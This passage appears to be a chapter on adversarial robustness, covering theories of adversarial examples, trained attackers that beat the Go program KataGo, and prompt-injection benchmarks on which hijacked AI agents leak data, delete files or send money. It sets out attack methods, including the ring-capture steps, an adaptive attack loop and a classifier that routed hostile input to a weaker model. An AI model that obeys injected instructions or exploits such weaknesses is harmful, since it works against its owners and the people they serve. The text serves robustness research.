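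Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of dimension, the number of values that make up an image, from the effect of the data. They enlarged images of handwritten digits by copying each pixel several times, and proved that the best possible robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. They then compared enlarged digits, which have 3,136 values per image, with small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, which have 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, so the variety of the images seems to matter more than their dimension. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make.

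Networks that classify handwritten digits have plenty of room for improvement. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.6 from the digits. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3.

The geometry does apply to a real photograph with heavy random noise added, because the noisy copies spread out in every direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) used a network's error rate on such copies to predict the distance to its nearest error. The prediction was 0.081 in one case, where an attack found an error at 0.159, and 0.246 in another, where an attack found one at 0.189. A network that often fails on noisy pictures therefore has adversarial examples nearby, and training that fixes one problem tends to reduce the other.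 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere result as a warning that is unlikely to explain practical attacks by itself.

Tightly packed data helps the defender in the data centre less than it helps with photographs. Ordinary e-mails may occupy a small part of the space of possible messages, but a stranger can send any message in that space. The defender could answer "don't know" to anything unusual. Shafahi and colleagues list this as a way around their theorems, with the drawback that an attacker can push legitimate inputs into the "don't know" region.

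### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Another explanation is that the network has learned patterns that really do predict the correct label, but that an attacker can disrupt. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an input x. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means it helps predict the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Many features could be useful without being robust, and nothing in ordinary training favors either kind.

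They tested this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fall into ten classes:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and calculate a small change that makes an ordinary network label it a cat.
2. Put the altered photograph, which still looks like a dog, in a new collection with the label "cat". Treat every photograph this way, always turning the same class into the same other class.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the new collection.
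4. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The changes must have contained real information about cats that people do not see. If they had been meaningless, the new network would have learned to call dogs cats and got almost everything wrong. Instead it got 43.7% right, when guessing would give 10%. In a version that chose each wrong label at random, so that the visible contents of the pictures did not indicate the label, it got 63.3%. A network trained on the original collection got 95.3%.

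Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. A network trained on it in the ordinary way was fairly robust, so the weakness depends on the data as well as on the training method. Their account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have probably learned the same fragile patterns. But the account may be incomplete. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful.

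If this account is right, predicting better will not remove the weakness and may add to it, because a better learner finds more patterns of both kinds. It helps to know which patterns an attacker can easily change. Suppose hostile programs often contain an unusual kind of padding. A scanner that uses this fact will be more accurate on last year's files, but an attacker can alter the padding in a second, so ignoring it makes the scanner harder to fool, though somewhat less accurate.

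The size of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on the task. In one mathematical model, Ilyas and colleagues show that robust training necessarily lowers accuracy. In a very similar model, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Robust training finds this classifier, while ordinary training finds a fragile one.

### More features than neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern of activity across several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. The directions overlap, so when one feature is active, others also appear slightly active.

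A network with two neurons can represent five features by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, each of its neighbours has a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, even if that neighbour is absent. The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.5, which works on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker who fully activates both neighbours of an absent feature raises its reading to about 0.62, and the network treats it as present.

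In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such a network represents more of the features when most of them are absent from most inputs. Networks that represented more features per neuron were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attack, except when the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Training on adversarial examples reduced both the number of features per neuron and the vulnerability.

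They also examined ResNet18, a real image classifier, with a tool that estimates which features are active. In the last layer they examined, the number of active features rose from about 126 on ordinary images to 351 on images altered by a strong attack, as one would expect if attacks work by switching on many overlapping features. But nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so the researchers could not show how much of its weakness superposition causes. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary. For instance, the weighted sum with 10,000 inputs computes a single score and is still easy to attack.

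In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this account with the one about fragile features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on adversarial examples made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The result is unusually neat partly because he made the strong features thirty times as large as the weak ones, and features in real data are unlikely to divide so cleanly.

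If superposition is a main cause of adversarial weaknesses, robustness requires more hardware. A network large enough to give every feature its own direction would avoid the overlap, and a superintelligence might have enough hardware for one, but it would presumably also want to represent many more features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes it as unresolved whether reducing the overlap in a network of fixed size can make the network more robust without making it worse at its task.

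### Too few weights for a smooth fit

Size also matters in a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure a network's fragility by its steepest slope L, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a network with p weights learns from n examples, each a list of d numbers, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the network fits its examples more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

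L ≥ c × √(nd/p)

where c depends on the amount of noise and on how closely the network fits. With as many weights as examples, p = n, the slope is at least around √d, which is 55 for inputs of 3,072 numbers. To bring it down to around 1, the network needs p = nd, or 3,072 weights for every example.

The proof starts from the same geometry as the sphere. In high dimensions, a function with a gentle slope has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that a particular function of slope L fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

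Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for the ImageNet photographs might need 10 to 100 billion weights, though they call this estimate highly speculative. Networks then being trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. If the estimate is right, the reason robust image classifiers did not exist in 2021 was that nobody had built a large enough network.

The theorem assumes noisy labels, and a developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the network fits the noise. It also assumes that the inputs are spread out enough for its geometric argument to hold. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a follow-up on classifiers, explains why the proof needs this assumption to reach a useful bound. The theorem's main limitation is that it gives a minimum size but does not guarantee that a network above that size will be smooth. The largest language models now have trillions of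 weights and people still attack them successfully, though these models also learn from far more data, which raises the minimum.

### Robust rules that are too hard to learn

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn but a robust one is computationally hard to learn. A robust classifier exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. But any algorithm that learns from averages over the data, as most known methods do, including the gradient training used for neural networks, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) goes further, presenting tasks for which every robust classifier is too slow to run in practice, even if the right rule is already known.

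This explanation, if true, would limit a superintelligence more than the others would. A superintelligence can collect more data, build larger networks and invent better training methods, but no physical computer could complete an exponential search in thousands of dimensions. But these tasks are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues hide a pattern in a few directions of a high-dimensional space, and a system that learned the pattern another way, such as by being told, could write down the robust rule immediately. Nobody has shown that recognising a hostile program or a fraudulent e-mail is a task of this kind.

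Bubeck and colleagues also showed that a lack of data is unlikely to be the obstacle to robustness. They proved that, under standard assumptions, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it, although the search may take exponential time.

### Tasks without errors, and errors nobody can find

Some tasks can be learned without any exploitable error. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 positions, so a developer can run a network on every one and correct it until it never loses. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team completed a proof that their program cannot lose from the standard starting position. Go has far too many positions for either approach, and even superhuman Go programs have exploitable weaknesses. Ruling out such weaknesses depends on being able to check the whole task, either case by case or by reasoning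 that covers many cases at once.

A defender may also be safe despite having errors, if no attacker can find them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) proved that this is possible in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They take a task with a vulnerable classifier and attach a digital signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature and rejects the input if it doesn't match. Adversarial examples still exist, because some altered input with the right signature would fool the classifier. But to produce one, an attacker has to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible. Garg, Jha and colleagues also construct a task in which the classifier must always give an answer and attackers with limited computing power still almost always fail.

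The first construction protects inputs that an honest party creates and an attacker can only alter. It would suit a defender that reads signed logs from its own machines. It does not protect against an e-mail from a stranger, who writes the whole message and can sign it too. The same kind of computational hardness can help an attacker. The hidden backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues put an adversarial example near every input, and only someone with the key can find these examples.

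### How robust have image classifiers become?

CIFAR-10 is a common benchmark for robustness. In the usual test, an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, and the score is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after a fixed set of strong attacks. This score is an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better attack might fool it on more images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a standard network labelled 94.8% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack.

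Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn reported that the best defence of 2018 had less than 50% accuracy on attacked images. A network from 2023 scored 71%, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%. Their network was about 94% accurate on unaltered images, where the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. They also measured how robustness grows with network size, data and computing power, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. They estimated that people would do no better, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. If so, part of the gap between 74% and 100% comes from the test rather than the networks.

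Progress since then looks slow. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks, the newest of which was the one from 2024. For each class, they generated many images that a network confidently placed in it, and measured in how many independent directions these images varied. The standard network's images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Most of the images in its "cat" class look like random noise, and there are so many of them that any picture is close to one. By the same measure, real photographs of a given class vary in only about 10 directions. The number was lower for more robust networks, but it was still about 250 for the most robust. In a few of the most robust networks' classes, the generated images began to look recognisably like horses, dogs and deer.

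The pattern across the 18 networks is clear, but it is a correlation, and a low figure might result from robustness rather than cause it. The comparison with people is also rough, because Salvatore and colleagues used ordinary photographs to represent human perception. People also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and grainy pictures, so the true human figure may be higher.

More data and better training help, though unevenly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested about three dozen image models against several kinds of attack and distortion. Average success rates ranged from below 10% on some models to above 60% on others. A superintelligence could probably continue this progress. But these tests mostly cover small or standard changes to existing pictures, and an attacker who can send any image has many more options.

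### Human vision as a test case

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn take humans as evidence that robust classifiers exist, since the changes that fool networks rarely fool people. A sufficiently advanced machine could presumably do whatever a brain does, so a superintelligence could have this robustness too.

Adversarial changes to images also affect people to some extent. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. The changes were designed to fool a group of networks, but they also pushed people's answers towards the wrong label. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps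 out of 255. A network may confidently call an altered elephant a clock, but the people in this study still saw what the pictures showed and leaned only slightly one way when they had to choose.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses a related experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most images, they guessed correctly well above chance. This shows that people have some understanding of how machines see, but not that the images fooled them.

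These findings fit the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since people and networks seem to respond to some of the same faint patterns. But they are weak evidence of how well human vision would resist an attack designed for it. An attacker with a network's weights can calculate which change to each pixel will do the most damage. Nobody can do this for a brain, so the researchers had to design their images against networks and hope that the effect would carry over to people. An attack built from a complete map of one person's visual system might work much better, and a defender whose weights had leaked would face that kind of attack.

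## Can a system far better than humans still lose to simple tricks?

Image classifiers recognise pictures at best about as well as people, so their failures may be a poor guide to a superintelligence. The board game Go is a better test, because programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. But researchers have trained attackers that beat one of the strongest programs almost every time, using a trick that a novice can learn to stop.

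### KataGo and the case for expecting robustness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which extends promising lines of play one position at a time and runs the network on each new position. Each step is called a visit, and more visits usually lead to a better move. Recent versions need only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

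KataGo learned by playing against itself. Search generally finds a better move than the network's first guess, so training adjusts the network to guess the move the search chose and to predict who went on to win. The improved network then makes the next search better. By 2022, this process had used as much computing as one V100 data-centre chip could do in 15,000 days.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give several reasons to expect a superhuman Go program to be hard to trick. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas a stranger can send an AI defender any message. One player's gain is the other's loss, so there is no basic trade-off between playing well and being robust. Self-play also trains the program against an opponent that is trying to beat it, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent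 can exploit.

KataGo is also much stronger than the best human players. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move.

### An attacker that plays Go badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker's network started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. A normal Go program looks ahead by assuming its opponent would play as it would. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict its replies, so it could search for positions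 that KataGo in particular handles badly. A random player would lose every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weak version and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attack exploited the scoring rules. Under KataGo's training rules, a player gets no credit for an area that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them. The attacker then passed too, ending the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

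They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched program with 4,096 visits per move.

The new attack works as follows:

1. The attacker builds a group of stones in an area that KataGo will try to surround.
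2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker places its own stones around the outside of the ring and gradually fills the empty points next to it.
4. KataGo could still save the ring, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last empty point and captures the whole ring, which is so large that KataGo cannot recover.

For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, so a safeguard triggered by that drop would have come too late. KataGo plays to win throughout, so the attack works by causing a misjudgement, not by taking control of it. A rule about passing could stop the first attack because passing is a definite action. The second attack is harder to block with a rule because it depends on whether a group is in danger, which the network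 itself has to judge.

The attacker is a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In ordinary play, the world's best player needed a two-stone head start to beat a later version of KataGo.

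Other leading Go programs lost to the same trick that beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also describe independent work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, an earlier program that learns in much the same way. Their attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

### Looking further ahead

More search made KataGo harder to beat. The attacker's win rate fell to 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. A defender judging thousands of messages a day could hardly spend that long on each one.

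Search has limited effect because it relies on the same network. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save it, and it may not detect the danger until one of its lines of play reaches the capture. Extra search corrects a mistake most easily when the consequences are only a few moves away.

### Three defences

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, with about half the original compute. It won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000, still by capturing rings.

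Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences and a longer run of this one. The original attacker never beat the KataGo network of December 2023. But further training against that network, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence, raised the attacker's win rate to 92%.

Researchers also found a different weakness in KataGo, called the gift attack. Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, a KataGo developer explains that the same shape is common in ordinary games and usually harmless. The developer found that the network's outputs did not change when the superko rule changed. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it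 affects almost no positions.

The second defence was a contest in nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. Attack games made up about 18% of the training games, far more than KataGo's developers had used. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. But the last attacker, trained with 26% as much computing as the last KataGo, still beat it often. The researchers also trained a fresh attacker against only the final network, using less than 5% of the computing used to train that network. This attacker also learned to capture rings, and won most games at 512 visits but hardly any at 4,096.

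The third defence used a different type of network. All the programs known to be vulnerable seemed to use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A ring's safety depends on stones that are far apart, so such a network might assess each stretch of the ring correctly but still misjudge the whole. The writer Gwern suggested this kind of explanation in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, and KataGo's developer had a similar idea. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, in which each point can use information from every other point directly. It reached roughly the level of the top human players when given 32,768 visits, but it also lost to ring attacks. Gwern then wrote that the explanation looked wrong.

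| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh ring attack | 512 | 81% |
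| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had already trained on positions from the two attacks on its predecessor. It faced a different attacker, so its higher loss rate at 65,536 visits doesn't mean that this training made it weaker.

The defences helped. No attacker in the table matched the original 97% at 4,096 visits or more, and the fresh attacker stalled at 4% however long it trained. But none of the defended programs was as robust as a human player, who can deal with rings of any shape after a short explanation.

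### Game-playing programs since 2024

KataGo itself now uses transformers. Its developers released the first official version that supports them in July 2026, and self-play switched to them over the following weeks, according to KataGo's training site. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than the old ones. Nobody seems to have published an attack on them, so it is unknown whether they still misjudge rings. The failure of the earlier vision transformer is a reason to suspect they do, but that network had less than a twentieth of the training KataGo had received by 2022.

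Training a program to superhuman play also takes less computing power than it used to. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. These scores measure its strength against people who play normally to win, as KataGo's record did before 2022.

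Tests with trained attackers give different results in different games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that two card-game programs were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against a trained attacker. The researchers made only one attack run per program, so the exact gap is uncertain. In a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that a program became steadily harder to exploit as its self-play continued.

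The training method also affects how easily a program can be exploited. *GARIP* (2026) examined games in which plain self-play can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. A modified method produced programs that were harder to exploit in those games. In a small game without such cycles, the programs trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit.

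### From Go to a more general system

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended tasks. The defender in the data centre faces many more possible inputs than KataGo does, and it has no scoring rule to show at the end of each day which of its decisions were wrong.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo's training suggests a plausible reason. The KataGo developer attributes the ring weakness to a shortage of examples. Large rings rarely appear when strong players meet, so self-play produces few of them, and what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough. KataGo cannot fill the gap by reading a book about Go or having its mistake explained in words, because it learns only from self-play. A more general AI could learn about rings from one sentence,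 as a person can, and then apply the idea to rings of every size.

This reply works less well for the gift attack. KataGo had seen that shape many times and learned from those examples to ignore a rule that almost never mattered. A system with much broader experience could form the same kind of habit. For example, an e-mail defender might learn from millions of harmless messages to ignore a certain header field, and an attacker could then exploit the one case in which that field matters.

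The experiments refute the idea that robustness comes automatically with skill. Training rewards a program for winning the games it usually plays, while an attacker looks for games it almost never plays. The same mismatch between training and attack appeared in the network that sorted points on two spheres. But the evidence from Go is much weaker against the idea that a superintelligence could become robust by working at it.

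KataGo's official defence used at most a few tenths of a percent of its training games. The nine-round contest was a more serious effort, but it produced only nine attackers, all of which used rings. According to the KataGo developer, fights involving rings vary enormously, and an attacker typically finds one or two that work and stops looking, so the nine attackers covered a very small sample of KataGo's weaknesses. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. A superintelligence could presumably generate them on a far larger scale. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

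Some older weaknesses have disappeared. Tony Wang points out that Go programs used to mishandle ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board, and a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. Developers knew about these problems and added specific countermeasures, so players can no longer use either to beat the top programs consistently. But the ring weakness apparently went unexploited for about three years after KataGo's release, despite heavy use by professionals and enthusiasts, until researchers trained a program to look for it.

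All these experiments also used a fixed opponent. KataGo lost to the same trick hundreds of times because its weights did not change between games. A defender that examined its losses and retrained could block each known attack with little effort, and Tseng and colleagues list defences that update during use as one option to try. A Go program can lose a thousand games while it learns, but a data centre's defender may have no chance to retrain if the first successful attack gives an intruder control of the machines.

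## Are more capable language models harder to hijack?

Developers can explain a weakness to a language model in words, which they can't do with KataGo. They can also train the model on many examples of prompt injection and let it reason before it acts. They have worked hard at this since about 2024, and a new model usually resists better than its predecessor on the same test. But a determined attacker can still succeed. In September 2026, Anthropic published a test in which an attacking program hijacked Claude Opus 5, one of the company's most capable models, in 91% of its attempts on a set of programming tasks.

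### How repetition changes the figures

A model's attack success rate can mean the share of single attempts that work, or the share of targets on which at least one of a stated number of attempts works. The two can differ greatly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured a rate of 4.7% with one attempt and 63% with 100 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

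Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and one attempt's result has no bearing on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.2%, 15 attempts give 3.0% and 1,000 attempts give 86%.

Measured rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts, as the table shows. The rows come from different tests, and only the last two models faced the same attacks, so the rows do not form a trend.

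| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's 2025 test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's early 2026 attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's early 2026 attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

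VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 are for the model without added safeguards and come from its system card, the safety test report a developer publishes with a new model. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted programming test, all 200 attempts on the same model failed, so a single figure for the model would mean little. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

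The measured rates are lower because attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, and an attack that fails on a hard one will probably fail again. For example, if no attack ever worked on 97 out of 100 tasks, and each attempt on the other three had a one-in-fifteen chance, the average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%, as for Opus 5. Fifteen attempts on every task would succeed on 1.9% of them, close to the measured 2.0%. A thousand attempts on every task would succeed on only 3%, whereas the formula predicts 86%.

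That helps the defender in the data centre if its owner can find the three weak tasks and stop using the network for them. If the attacker finds them first, the average does not protect the defender, because at least one of a thousand attempts on any of the three would almost certainly succeed. The attacker can also change method after a failure, so no fixed probability describes the chance of success.

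Suppose an AI defender reads a million hostile messages a day, and its owner will accept a 1% chance of a hijacking in a year. If the messages are independent and equally dangerous, each can have at most about a 3 in 100 billion chance of success. The lowest single-attempt success rate for any model in Gray Swan's 2026 results is 0.1%, over thirty million times higher. Most real hostile messages are much cruder than Gray Swan's, so the true gap is smaller, but a few more rounds of ordinary improvement seem unlikely to close it. An owner could instead limit what a hijacked model can do, which is the purpose of isolation designs.

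### Results on a shared set of attacks

The best comparison between companies' models is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which it built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. Participants in public contests wrote attacks on leading models, and Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept those that worked on several models. The targets are AI agents that write software, use online tools or operate a computer through its screen. Attackers try to make the agents take a harmful, irreversible action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

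The version in the Opus 5 card of July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, used a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week, used a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, July set | Within 15 attempts, September sets |
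|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

Two models appear in both columns, and both did worse in September. The newer attacks are probably the main reason, although Anthropic also changed the safeguards around Opus 5 between the tests. On the same attacks, Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing it with Opus 5's July rate would understate the improvement, because the new model would seem only to have halved the rate.

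The safeguards differ between companies too. In July, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards, but it tested the other models through their public services, which may have included safeguards. In September, the Claude models had Anthropic's usual classifiers against misuse, which are smaller networks that block dangerous requests, but none of its protections specific to prompt injection. OpenAI's figure for Astra includes safeguards. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the contests, because attacks written against a particular model tend to work best on that model.

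Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was mostly in operating a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% when it wrote software and 0.0% when it used tools. Figures from other benchmarks cannot go in the table because their tasks and attacks differ. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.33, or 33%, on AgentDojo, a separate public test.

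### Attackers that adapt

The attacks in such a benchmark are fixed before the test begins. People wrote them to beat earlier models, usually without knowing what defence they would later face, and they don't change in response to the new model. Developers can also train a model on similar attacks. A low score therefore shows that old attacks no longer work, but not that the model would resist an attacker who writes new ones when earlier attempts fail.

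In *The attacker moves second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that persuade a model to break its own rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used careful wording of the model's instructions, extra training, filters that scan the input, or hidden checks meant to detect when a model has stopped doing its assigned task.

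The researchers' automated attacks all followed the same cycle:

1. Propose a batch of attacks.
2. Run them against the defended model.
3. Score how close each came to success.
4. Use the scores to produce a better batch, and repeat.

The researchers produced the next batch of attacks using methods that included gradients, reinforcement learning (training that rewards an attacking model for success) and a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. The attacks broke most of the twelve defences more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who beat every defence they faced. Many of the defences were research prototypes on fairly small models, so the result does not give a failure rate for commercial products. It does show that the original near-zero attack success rates were a poor guide to how the defences would perform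 against an attacker who adapts.

Gray Swan's Shade is an adaptive attacker of this kind, and the 91% figure for Opus 5 comes from tests with it. Gray Swan trains Shade on a set of test scenarios and then gives it 200 attempts at each. It trained the earlier version against older Claude models. The September card includes results for that version and for a new one that trained for longer on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked the same 40 programming scenarios, and all the models below used extended reasoning.

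| Model | Earlier attacker | New attacker | New attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

The percentages are the shares of single attempts that succeeded. With the same tasks and the same model, Opus 5, a better attacker raised the rate from under 3% to over 90%. Probes are additional classifiers that inspect incoming material before the model acts on it. They cut the rate for Opus 5 by four-fifths, but 200 attempts were still enough to break every scenario at least once.

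Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but unrealistically generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and they risk detection with every failure. This objection is fair for an ordinary user's e-mail assistant but weaker for a defender that a well-funded rival wants to break. If the defender runs on a commercial model, the rival can buy access to the same model and practise in private. A secret model would make practice harder, though Gray Swan's earlier attacker had some success on new Claude models after training only on old ones.

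The figures for the Fable models include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the product passes it any request that a classifier suspects concerns hacking. In the new attacker's test, this happened to about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded only on requests that the older model answered, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the requests that the classifier let through may have been easier to resist. The result also shows how a safeguard against misuse can make a system easier to hijack, by sending hostile input to a weaker component.

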